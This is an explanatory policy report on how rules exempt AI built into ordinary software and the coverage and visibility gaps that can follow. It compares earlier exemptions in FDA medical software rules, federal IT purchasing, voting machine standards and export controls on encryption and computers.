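# AI inside ordinary software: how exemptions for embedded features work and whether they leave oversight gaps

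## How rules decide which software they cover

Every rule about artificial intelligence (AI) has a scope, the wording that determines which products it covers. Scope was fairly easy to define when most AI came as separate programs built for one job, such as software that a bank bought to score loan applicants. AI is now also one of many functions in word processors, mail programs, web browsers and medical record systems. Many rules exempt such ordinary products, or cover a product only if its main or declared purpose is one that lawmakers meant to regulate. There are sensible reasons for these exemptions, but the AI inside an exempt product can come to do far more than it did when the exemption was written.

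### How a general-purpose model gets into a product

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. Its range comes from its training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that older, task-specific systems learn one job from examples of that job done correctly. A developer who wants a different job done usually builds a new system. A general-purpose language model instead learns by filling in missing words in a huge body of text. In doing so, it builds an internal representation of language, and the same representation works for summarizing a contract, writing computer code or sorting a pile of applications. The developer doesn't need to know which of these tasks a customer has in mind.

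*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in requests and gives out results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The developer of a model and the seller of a system may have different legal duties, so the distinction matters, but lawmakers have drawn it poorly. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and the definitions of a model often did little more than refer back to systems.

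An embedded feature is an AI function inside a product that also does other things. A supplier can create one by building the model into the product. Google does this with its Chrome browser, which downloads the Gemini Nano model to the user's computer. The files take up about 4 gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026), and some users were puzzled to find them on their disks in the spring of 2026.

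More often, the model stays on its developer's computers, and the product sends it the user's text over a network and displays the response. The product does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. A small company can use an API to offer a customer-service chatbot that runs on a much larger company's model.

A plug-in adds one company's AI model to another company's product. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, offers one for Microsoft Word that answers questions about the open document, edits selected passages and fills in templates.

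By any of these routes, the supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name or the customer's contract. If the software calls the model over a network, the supplier only has to send the requests to a different model, and nothing changes on the user's machine. For the user, updates to Chrome's built-in model are much the same. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that the browser looks for a new version when it starts and keeps using the old one while the new one downloads in the background. Web pages that rely on the model cannot query its version. According to an exchange between Ellis and Steiner (2025) in Chrome's developer discussion group, the user won't know that an update has happened, though a developer can look up the installed version on a special page. A supplier can also keep the existing model and extend what it does by training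 it further or connecting it to new sources of information.

Updates of this kind spread widely because many products may depend on one model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in one update can pass to many products further down the chain, particularly when companies communicate badly. Improvements spread the same way, as do new abilities that customers didn't request.

### Six kinds of boundary

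Lawmakers first have to define AI, and a broad definition covers a great deal of software. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, listed machine learning and logic-based methods among the techniques that made software "AI". *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would cover almost all existing and future software. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) had already argued that laws should define their scope by specific sources of risk instead of the term "AI". These could be techniques (such as reinforcement learning), applications (such as facial recognition) or capabilities (such as acting on the physical world). Many rules have instead kept a broad definition of AI and added further limits on which software they cover.

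- Main purpose. A primary-purpose test covers a product only if AI, or the regulated function, is its main purpose. A June 2026 draft of a US government contract clause, for instance, made an exception where the language model was "incidental to the primary purpose" of what the government was buying, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.
- Declared purpose. The use that a provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents settles whether the rule applies; the EU AI Act makes heavy use of this idea, under the name "intended purpose".
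- Wide commercial availability. The rule leaves out products that anyone can buy. In OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office tells federal agencies to consider, among other things, whether a product is "widely available to the public for commercial use".
- Human review of the output. The rule covers software whose output largely settles a decision, and leaves out software whose output a person weighs along with other things. US federal policy, for example, reserves the label "high-impact" for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, in the summary that congressional auditors give in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).
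- Significant feature. A material-feature test covers a product if AI is an important part of it, even when it is not the main part. The final version of the same US contract clause, which Wiley describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, extends to tools in which a language model is "a material feature" and handles government data.
- Numerical threshold. The rule applies above a set number. It may be a compute threshold, which counts the calculations that went into training a model, or simply a price, as in cities where employees can buy cheap software on a purchasing card without a formal review.

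Rules often combine several of these tests, which respond differently to software updates. Under a primary-purpose test, a word processor remains a word processor however capable its assistant becomes, until the assistant becomes the product's main purpose. Under a material-feature test, a single release can change whether the software is covered. A declared-purpose test depends on what the provider writes, so the result doesn't change when a user puts the software to some other use.

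Officials can check numerical thresholds. Wang and colleagues grant this, and add that a threshold lets regulators act before a dangerous system exists. But they object that such thresholds measure the wrong thing. A compute threshold can cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that needs little computing but spreads misinformation. It also becomes outdated quickly as developers learn to do more with less computing. They would accept such thresholds only for severe and plausible risks that stem from the technology itself, where rules about use are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harm. Most governments instead define the covered models in words. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI in some form. Fifteen of those rely entirely on a written description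 of the model, on the type of content it generates, or on a combination of the two. Korea and the European Union alone go further, with a test of capability and a power to designate particular models.

### Why rules exempt ordinary products

The most obvious reason to exempt embedded features is cost. If every product with a spelling checker needed an AI assessment, buyers would spend time and money on thousands of programs that nobody considers dangerous. Review also causes delay. GAO found that US agencies can set suitable terms when they plan an AI purchase themselves, but the process is long and may slow adoption. Agencies get upgrades sooner when they take what a supplier offers.

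Exemptions also act as a rough filter that lets the few available reviewers concentrate on serious risks. In interviews with city employees reported in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a procurement director in one US city said price thresholds exist for this purpose, to "triage risk".

The most substantial reason is that general law already applies. Employment, credit, housing and public benefits all had their own rules long before ChatGPT, and regulators applied them to earlier automated systems. A law against hiring discrimination covers how employers treat applicants, whether they use a specialist ranking program, a word processor or pen and paper. Wang and colleagues build on this to argue more broadly that regulators should target uses and consequences. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with loan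 decisions, and these uses raise quite different problems. A single rule for the model would therefore, they argue, be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

That argument only partly supports exempting a product from AI rules. If what matters is how AI is used, that holds inside a word processor too, so a product's category is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Price is a poor guide for similar reasons. An IT leader in the city interviews recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier. A price threshold would have classed that tool among the safest the city used.

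General law is also limited because much of it provides a remedy after somebody has suffered harm, whereas AI rules typically require testing, documentation or notice beforehand. An applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications is unlikely to bring a claim. An exemption for embedded AI could also reward a supplier for putting a sensitive function inside an exempt product instead of selling it separately. Wang and colleagues point to a similar response to European rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules covered one laboratory technique, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to get similar crops outside the rules. The example is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that any AI supplier has used an exemption this way.

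### Coverage gaps and visibility gaps

When AI is built into ordinary software, two kinds of oversight gap can follow. In a coverage gap, a product does what a rule was written to govern, but no duty under that rule applies to it. For example, an agency may lawfully skip an assessment because the product is exempt. In a visibility gap, a duty does apply, but the people who should comply with it or enforce it do not know that the AI is there or what it is used for. An agency might then skip a required assessment because nobody noticed the new feature.

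The US government's list of its own AI uses can miss embedded AI even though the reporting rules don't exempt it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told most agencies to list their AI uses, whether the AI stood alone or was embedded in another system. But an agency can list only the AI its staff know about, and agencies sometimes receive AI they didn't order. GAO describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking building and equipment maintenance and received a chatbot with it, which the supplier had offered as an extra. GAO examined only 13 purchases closely and did not choose them as a representative sample, so this case doesn't show how often this happens.

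Private companies have the same trouble after the purchase. TechTarget reports that they usually vet software for the data it handles and the outsiders who can see that data, and that the approval goes out of date when an update adds AI. The law firm Marks & Clerk gives the example of a note-taking program that starts sending transcripts to another company's language model, with perhaps a line about the change in the release notes. TechTarget also cites a February 2026 Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives, in which 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. The poll covers AI projects in general, so it gives little indication of how many began as a feature in an existing program.

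Lawmakers can close a coverage gap by changing the rule, but closing a visibility gap requires getting information to the right person, through a supplier notice, an inventory, or a single office that handles all software. Sellers in the city interviews, however, did not disclose basic facts about their AI unless buyers asked, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which governments could not find out what data had been used to train the systems they were using.

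An exemption can also produce both gaps at once, because the procedure it removes is often how anyone would have found out about the software. In some of the cities, purchases under the price threshold skipped formal review, so the employees responsible for AI governance didn't know what their colleagues were using. One city avoided this by sending even free and donated software through a central review.

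### One word processor in four versions

Rules that differ in wording and country are easier to compare when applied to the same product. The invented example here is an ordinary word processor that anyone can buy and many offices already use.

- Version A corrects spelling. It underlines a word that it does not recognize and suggests another, and the user accepts the suggestion or ignores it.
- Version B drafts and summarizes. The user asks for a letter, or for one page in place of a forty-page report, and a general-purpose model supplies text that the user can edit.
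- Version C ranks job applications when a user asks. A manager opens a folder of sixty applications and types a request for the best five, in order, with reasons. The supplier has neither built a separate hiring tool nor advertised one.
- Version D acts by itself across mail and files. It is an AI agent, meaning a model that developers have connected to tools and memory so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Given the goal of filling a vacancy, it finds the applications in the manager's mail, compares them with the job description, writes to the candidates it prefers and files the rest.

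All four versions share a name and a license, so an office that signed a three-year contract for version A could have version D by the time the contract ends. The supplier adds a general-purpose model to get from A to B. It doesn't have to change anything to get from B to C, because the model that summarizes a report can also rank applications if someone asks it to. Version D needs new tools and permission to use them, but it may use the same model.

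## 1987–2016: Early exemptions in medicine, government purchasing and voting machines

Regulators faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s, when hospitals, government agencies and election offices began to do regulated work on ordinary computers. In all three fields, US officials exempted common software or equipment with built-in computing. Each exemption relied on an assumption about what the software would do or how people would use it.

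### Medical software and "competent human intervention"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which the law defines broadly to include any machine, "contrivance" or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. At a January 1996 workshop summarized by FDA (1996), FDA official Harvey Rudolph said that much medical software is a component or accessory of a device, and that other software would probably count as a "contrivance".

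Because the definition depends on intention, a seller could turn an ordinary computer into a medical device by advertising it as one. *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software*, an internet forum post (Horn, 1991), describes a mainframe maker whose advertisement said that a hospital using its machines could deliver superior care. This was a medical claim, so in theory the company had to get FDA clearance for its mainframe. Horn wrote that in practice somebody phones the company and tells it to stop running the ad.

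FDA published a draft policy on computer products in 1987. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list four kinds of software that the draft freed from registration, listing and premarket notification:

- general-purpose articles;
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice;
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research;
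- programs that gave a competent person the opportunity to intervene.

Makers of software that excluded such intervention had to notify FDA before selling it. A second draft in 1989 repeated the policy.

The last exemption covered systems intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs" (FDA, quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*). For example, a clinician could use their judgment and experience to check the output.

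The two exemptions applied differently to the word processor from the running example. The exemption for general-purpose articles covered it when a doctor wrote up notes in it, whatever happened to the notes afterward. The exemption for human intervention depended on whether someone had a chance to intervene between the output and the patient. If a clinic let version D send dosage instructions to patients by itself, nobody would have that chance, yet its maker could still call it a general-purpose article.

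FDA never adopted the policy in final form. Rudolph told the 1996 workshop that no software policy existed, only a "draft" several years old, while Watson and colleagues describe the 1989 draft as the agency's working policy for almost 20 years. Rudolph still defended the need for exemptions, saying that applying every device rule to all medical software would put "a tremendous burden" on the agency and on medicine. He suggested judging software by the harm a failure could do, and his criteria included the seriousness of the disease, the time available for using the information and the clarity of the algorithm.

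Companies had trouble telling whether the FDA regulated their software. According to Horn, makers of blood bank software had not realized that a database for tracking donations was a medical device, and FDA action closed about a third of them. The agency's inspectors could also examine an ordinary spreadsheet program if a drug or device factory used it to calculate a quality measure, and they did not presume that off-the-shelf software worked.

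FDA withdrew the draft in January 2005, but its notice listed the document as both current and withdrawn, so FDA published a correction in February. FDA later explained in *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) that medical use of software had grown so much, and the products had become so varied and complex, that a single software policy was impractical. It preferred to regulate according to the risk to a patient if the product failed.

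The 2011 rule applied that approach to systems that only transfer, store, convert or display data from medical devices. By default, new kinds of device fall into class III, the strictest, and need FDA approval before sale. FDA moved these data systems to class I and exempted them from premarket notification, but their makers still had to follow quality rules and report adverse events. A system intended for anything more lost this lighter treatment, so a supplier who added analysis to a data display could change the product's legal class. Under the old label of "general-purpose article", the same addition would not necessarily have changed it.

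### The Cures Act puts a similar idea into statute

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five groups of software functions from the definition of a device. Four of them cover hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, and the transfer or display of test results. The fifth covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) divides the fifth exclusion into four conditions, all of which a function must meet:

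- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
- Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
- Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
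- Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

The last condition resembles the 1987 exemption. In *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, Konnoth finds the same argument about independent clinical judgment in the 1987 notice, a 2013 policy report and FDA's guidance on the Cures Act, and calls it "remarkably stable". This continuity doesn't show that Congress worked from the 1987 text, and there is an important difference in wording. The 1987 draft's test was whether a competent person could step in before harm occurred, while the statute also requires that the software be intended to let the professional examine the reasons for its advice.

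The statute also has more force than the draft. FDA could withdraw its own policy, but Congress took these functions out of the agency's jurisdiction, as *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) explains. However, Konnoth notes that the health secretary can restore oversight of a function by finding that it "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", giving public notice, taking comments and issuing a rule.

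Because the exclusions apply to functions, a patient record system can contain both regulated and unregulated software. A maker cannot exempt an image-analysis tool by building it into an exempt record system. But whether a function is regulated still depends on what the maker intends it to do, so a doctor who asks an ordinary word processor for a diagnosis does not make it a medical device.

### Could doctors check the software?

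Both the 1987 draft and the Cures Act assume that a professional can catch a bad recommendation, which Konnoth doubts. A doctor may notice that an X-ray machine has malfunctioned because the picture is blurred, but wrong data in a patient record can look normal. In surgery or intensive care, there may also be no time to reflect. And if doctors follow the software only when it agrees with what they already think, it is unclear what the software adds.

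Lawyers saw problems with the statute's wording early on. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone* (2017) argued that independent review could not require a doctor to understand the code, and that showing the clinical basis for a recommendation should be enough. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* found it unclear how FDA would judge whether a professional relied "primarily" on the software. An early FDA draft said that users should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. *Genetic database software as medical devices* warns that this safeguard becomes meaningless when an algorithm is too complex for a reviewer to second-guess. FDA later interpreted the conditions in 2022 guidance and in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

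Few cases of actual harm are documented. Konnoth cites a senior FDA official's 2010 testimony acknowledging 260 reports of malfunctioning record systems since 2008. For the two years to July 2024, FDA describes three reports about exempt decision support, including a tool that failed to warn of some drug allergies, but none involved harm to a patient. In a separate case, a data system displayed the wrong patient's name in a record, which led to a misdiagnosis and improper surgery. Konnoth had this kind of error in mind, since the clinicians had no blurred picture to alert them.

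FDA found more benefits than risks overall. In one study, test orders and antibiotic use fell after a tool began reminding staff when a urine test was appropriate. But the small number of adverse reports is weak evidence of safety. Device makers must report such events, so removing software from the definition of a device also removes a source of information about its failures.

A doctor's review also does not guard against advice that somebody has paid to influence. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) describes a US government settlement with Practice Fusion, a maker of decision support software that had taken kickbacks from a drug company that wanted to increase opioid prescribing. A doctor could read the recommendation without knowing about the payment. The government pursued the company over the kickbacks, so a law that applied whether or not the software counted as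 a medical device partly closed the oversight gap.

### Thermostats, scanners and the "principal function" test

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, originally the Information Technology Management Reform Act, required federal agencies to plan and oversee their spending on information technology. Its definition of information technology, in *40 USC 11101*, covers equipment that an agency uses to acquire, store, analyze, move or display data automatically, and expressly includes software. It excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a federal contract". For example, if a company repairing an agency's roof buys a computer for its own payroll, the agency's technology rules do not cover that computer.

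The purchasing regulation added a second exclusion that the statute does not contain. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Information Technology Management Reform Act of 1996* (1997), issued by the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, excluded equipment with "imbedded information technology that is used as an integral part of the product". The exclusion applies only to equipment "the principal function of which is not" handling data or information. The agencies gave two examples of how this primary-purpose test works.

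A thermostat contains a small computer and takes in temperature data, but people buy it to control heating. The computing is integral to the product, and handling information is not its principal function, so it is clearly not information technology.

The other example is medical equipment "where information technology is integral to its operation". This fits an infusion pump, whose main function is to deliver a drug, better than a scanner, whose main function is arguably to acquire and display information about a patient. The example appears to exclude the scanner anyway, which shows that whether a product is excluded depends heavily on how an official describes its function.

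All four versions of the word processor count as information technology. The statute covers software by name, and handling text is a word processor's main function, so adding a general-purpose model does not change its classification. The 1997 exclusion protected products that were not mainly computers. Later US rules on buying AI exempted common commercial products, including word processors, from certain duties. Both approaches depend on what a product mainly is, but this similarity does not show that the later drafters borrowed from the earlier rule.

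By 2006, Congress had added "analysis and evaluation" to the activities that make equipment information technology under the government's definition (DoD, GSA and NASA, 2006). A definition in a separate part of the purchasing rules, 48 CFR 739.002, has no principal-function exclusion in the 2025 version reproduced by CustomsMobile. It excludes only equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally under a contract that does not require its use.

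The 1997 exclusion made sense if the computing inside a machine raised few concerns beyond the machine's own job. Network connections weakened that assumption, because a connected thermostat can give an intruder a way into other systems even if it controls the heating correctly. Congress responded with the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which called for security standards for connected devices that agencies own or control, including devices that are not conventional information technology. FDA's device rules already addressed some of the same concerns for medical equipment. Neither law is evidence of how often the purchasing exclusion itself caused an agency to miss a risk.

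### Commercial software inside voting machines

Voting machine makers also relied on ordinary commercial software. The Federal Election Commission's voluntary standards, which many states adopted, called for independent laboratories to examine the source code that runs an election. The 2002 version exempted unmodified, general-purpose commercial products such as operating systems, database programs and web browsers from that review. A laboratory still had to confirm which version the machine used and that the voting company had not changed it. If the company had changed part of the product, the laboratory had to review that part. The 2005 federal guidelines kept the exemption.

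There were practical reasons for this exemption. A voting company usually could not hand over the source code of Windows, and a laboratory would have needed a very long time to review millions of lines. Because Windows was widely used, there was also some reason to expect other customers to find serious faults. But those customers do not use Windows to keep a ballot secret, and they may never notice a fault that matters only in an election.

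Douglas Jones, a computer scientist who examined voting machines for Iowa, gave a House committee an example in 2001. After a Windows upgrade, one machine's display could reveal something about the previous voter's choice. The voting company had not altered Windows, and the change was harmless in an office program, but it compromised the secrecy of the vote.

The word "unmodified" was also hard to apply to Windows CE, which some voting machines ran. Microsoft supplied it as a set of components for hardware makers to adapt to their own devices, so two machines could both run Windows CE without running the same software. Checking that a product was genuine also did not establish that it was secure in a voting system. In California's 2007 review of voting systems, security testers broke into a Diebold election management server through weaknesses in Windows as Diebold had delivered and installed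 it.

A federal advisory committee proposed a narrower exemption in 2007. Software would count as commercial off-the-shelf only if many different people used it for many different purposes and it had not been changed for the voting system. The committee put adapted products such as Windows CE in another category. The Election Assistance Commission, which had taken over the standards, included parts of the committee's work in its 2015 guidelines.

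Its 2021 guidelines added a safeguard that does not depend on anyone reading all the code. They require that an error or fault in a voting system cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. For example, officials can compare the machine's count with paper ballots that voters can check. The comparison protects the count even when the fault lies in commercial software, though it would not have prevented the loss of secrecy that Jones described.

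If a voting system included the word processor from the running example, its supplier could replace version A with version D and still describe the program as unmodified. Under the 2002 standards, a laboratory would have to confirm the new version but would still be exempt from reading its code.

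## 1991–2021: Export controls on encryption, fast computers and intrusion software

Export officials also had to decide when something built into an ordinary product should bring the whole product under a rule. Many governments require a company to get a license before it sends certain countries "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A fast computer, for example, can help design a passenger aircraft or a nuclear weapon.

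During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated these controls through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was founded in 1996. Its members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each member enforces the lists through its own laws. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the dual-use list.

COCOM's General Software Note had already exempted most common software by letting companies freely export mass-market and public-domain programs. Digital Data Security Limited, which sold an encryption toolkit and so had a stake in the matter, attributed the exemption to the "unrealistic and anachronistic nature" of COCOM. The Wassenaar members kept the note, but soon disagreed with software makers about whether it should cover encryption.

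### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments feared that foreign armies and criminals would use it to hide their messages, and the United States kept dual-use encryption on its munitions list, alongside weapons. It moved these products to the Commerce Department's list on December 6, 1996, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010).

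Strong encryption remained controlled after the move. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1996), a company could export ordinary products with keys of up to 56 bits after a one-time review, but only if it promised to build or market "recoverable" encryption, which gives authorized people another way to get the key. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The limit on key length therefore capped the work a spy agency would need to break a message by trying every key.

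In December 1998 the Wassenaar members rewrote the mass-market exemption. Until then, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters*, their list had covered encryption of any key length unless a specific exemption or the General Software Note applied. A new Cryptography Note exempted mass-market hardware as well as software, but only with keys of up to 64 bits. The change helped hardware makers but placed companies that sold stronger encryption software to the public under control for the first time.

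The Internet Architecture Board and a sister committee, which oversee the internet's technical standards, wrote in *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) that they "deplore" the changes. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, pointed out that public-domain software stayed off the list, apparently including the free version of the encryption program PGP. A company might therefore need a license to sell software abroad that anyone could download for free.

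The United States adopted the Cryptography Note in a January 2000 rule (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2000). Companies still had to submit a product for review before they could use the exemption, but they no longer had to report exports of desktop programs such as browsers and e-mail software. The Wassenaar members later dropped the 64-bit limit too.

### The primary-function test of 2009

The mass-market exemption did little for products that contained encryption but that nobody bought for it, such as industrial machines sold in small numbers. In 2008 the United States excused what it called "ancillary cryptography" from some review and reporting, under a rule in the Federal Register (2008). The Wassenaar members agreed on a broader exemption in December 2009, known as Note 4, which took qualifying products off the encryption list altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying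 Encryption Items* sets out its conditions, all of which a product had to meet:

- Its primary function, or set of functions, is not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information. Computing includes operating systems and computer parts, and networking includes running and managing a network. A product that sends, receives or stores information can still qualify if it does so in support of medical records management, entertainment, mass commercial broadcasting or digital rights management.
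- The encryption does nothing except support that primary function.
- The exporter will, when necessary, give the authorities enough detail to check the other two conditions.

Before applying these conditions, an exporter had to work out whether the product used or contained encryption. The bureau counted encryption that the operating system or another company's library performed for the product, and encryption that came with the product but was never used by it. A separate note then excluded products specially designed for medical use, and the exporter applied Note 4 to the rest.

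The bureau's examples show how the test works. Suppose a car repair shop offers a phone app through which customers and mechanics exchange encrypted messages about repairs. The encryption means the app needs an exemption. It passes because its main function is to help with car repair and the messages only serve that purpose, provided that the shop can explain how the app works to officials if asked. A general chat app may use the same encryption, but it fails the first condition because its main function is communication.

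The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* distinguishes computers in the same way. A child's laptop that connects only to one literacy site passes the primary-function test because its function is teaching children to read, while an ordinary laptop fails because it offers a general set of functions for many uses. The more general a product was, the less likely it was to escape the controls.

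An ordinary word processor that can encrypt documents probably fails too, because its main function is to process and store information. It can still use the mass-market exemption, since anyone can buy it. A special edition written for one foreign customer would probably lose that exemption, even if it did the same things. All four versions from the running example get the same result, because the rule concerns their encryption and not their AI.

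In 2016 the Wassenaar members agreed to reword Note 4, and the United States followed in August 2017. The new text lists what the controls cover instead of what they leave out. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the scope did not change. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, compared the two texts in Export Law Blog's *BIS Implements Wassenaar’s Note 4 Amendment* (2017) and concluded that the new one would be harder to explain to clients. Some of them already refused to believe that a program was covered when the operating system did the encrypting.

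The rewording also specified how to treat a product whose encryption serves a secondary function. Officials look at the component that does the encrypting, and if it would need a license when sold separately, the whole product needs one. A car with an ordinary mobile phone built into it needs no license, because the phone qualifies for the mass-market exemption. Burns's example of a product that would need one was the shoe phone of the television spy Maxwell Smart, assuming it used nonstandard encryption, even though the main purpose of a shoe is walking.

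Under a December 1998 rule, the US Department of Commerce let companies export new releases of a product without another technical review as long as nobody had "modified or enhanced" its encryption capacity. When the rules changed in 2010, most older classifications stayed valid only if the encryption functions were the same. An exporter could add a spelling checker or a new menu without going back to the government, but lengthening the encryption key could require a new review.

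### Computers

In 1991, the Commerce Department began using a computer's speed to decide whether exporting it required a license. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from the machine's design. The limit depended on the buyer's country. From 1996, exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while the limit for a third tier of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. A 1997 law also required exporters to notify the department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

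These limits were meant for powerful machines, but by 1999 ordinary chips were passing them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the manufacturers' estimates for products on sale that October:

| Processor | Number of processors | Estimated MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium III, 733 MHz | 1 | 1,710 |
| AMD Athlon, 700 MHz | 1 | 2,130 |
| Motorola G4, 400 MHz | 1 | 2,469 |
| Intel Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz | 8 | 8,983 |

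The Motorola chip powered Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, announced that the US government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Apple ran an advertisement about this that featured tanks. Apple could actually sell a G4 to a civilian in Moscow if it gave notice and no agency objected, though a sale to the Russian military required a license. In July 1999 President Clinton had already announced that the 2,000 limit would rise to 6,500. The White House (2000) dates the new notification level to January 23, 2000, after which the G4 was no longer treated as a supercomputer.

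Sony's PlayStation 2 fell under a different rule, Japan's requirement for a license to export more than $472 worth of goods that could have military uses. A console cost $376, so anyone taking two abroad needed permission, the Los Angeles Times reported in April 2000 in *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Violators could face up to five years in prison. Japanese newspapers wrote that the console processed images quickly enough to help guide missiles. The games journalist Hong reported that officials had first acted in March because of the console's encryption and turned to its other components in April.

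Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan by then. It said the restrictions meant little more than extra paperwork, and the government soon simplified them. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," the trade minister said, as quoted in Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). Officials had put the console in a different category, although its components had not changed.

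The American limits kept rising, and the one for civilian buyers in third-tier countries grew 27-fold in six years. The government raised it from 7,000 to 12,300 in July 1999, to 20,000 in February 2000 and to 28,000 that August, when it also abolished the separate military limit. In January 2002, President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

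The president's 1999 report to Congress concluded that computers at any performance level could be useful for significant military work, and it listed antisubmarine sensors and advanced aircraft among the uses for machines being freed from controls. It argued that these machines had become too widely available to control. In August 2000, officials expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, and they set the new limit slightly above that.

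GAO found the argument only partly convincing. Faster processors were on sale worldwide, which officials called uncontrollable, but that was because the United States mostly did not control their export. American companies and their partners still dominated the market for more powerful computers, so foreign competition was weaker than the president's report implied.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS, the unit used to measure computer performance, was "outdated and invalid". The rating depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between parts. Experts had found in 1997 that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

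A bigger problem was that the limits applied to single machines. People could link cheap computers into a cluster, and clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. One was running at a research center in India, a third-tier country. Clusters took a lot of manual work to run, and they did not suit problems that cannot be divided into pieces for separate machines to solve at once. But for the jobs clusters could do, the limit on single machines no longer kept buyers from getting that much computing power.

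Buyers could also upgrade a machine after delivery. A seller could export a computer with room for four processors but only one installed, without a license, and the buyer could add three more. One proposal that GAO collected was to rate each computer by the highest performance it could reach with upgrades. Critics replied that the buyer might later install a faster generation of chips, which nobody could have rated at the time of sale. Sandia National Laboratory proposed removing controls on any computer that had sold a certain number of units domestically, perhaps 100 or 500. A government official objected that sales figures give no information about national security.

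The US government eventually replaced MTOPS with another unit, Adjusted Peak Performance, which a rule in the Federal Register (2016) was still revising. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that the computer industry thought the restrictions only hurt American business, while other critics complained that presidents kept raising the limits without properly explaining the effect on national security.

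### Intrusion software

The third dispute was over programs that break into other people's computers. The Wassenaar members added a control on them in 2013, after reports that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to take or change data or make the device run instructions supplied from outside.

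The members listed the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not list the software itself, because a victim whose phone carried it across a border would then be an exporter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) quotes the later American wording, which covers systems and equipment "specially designed" or modified for creating, delivering or operating such software.

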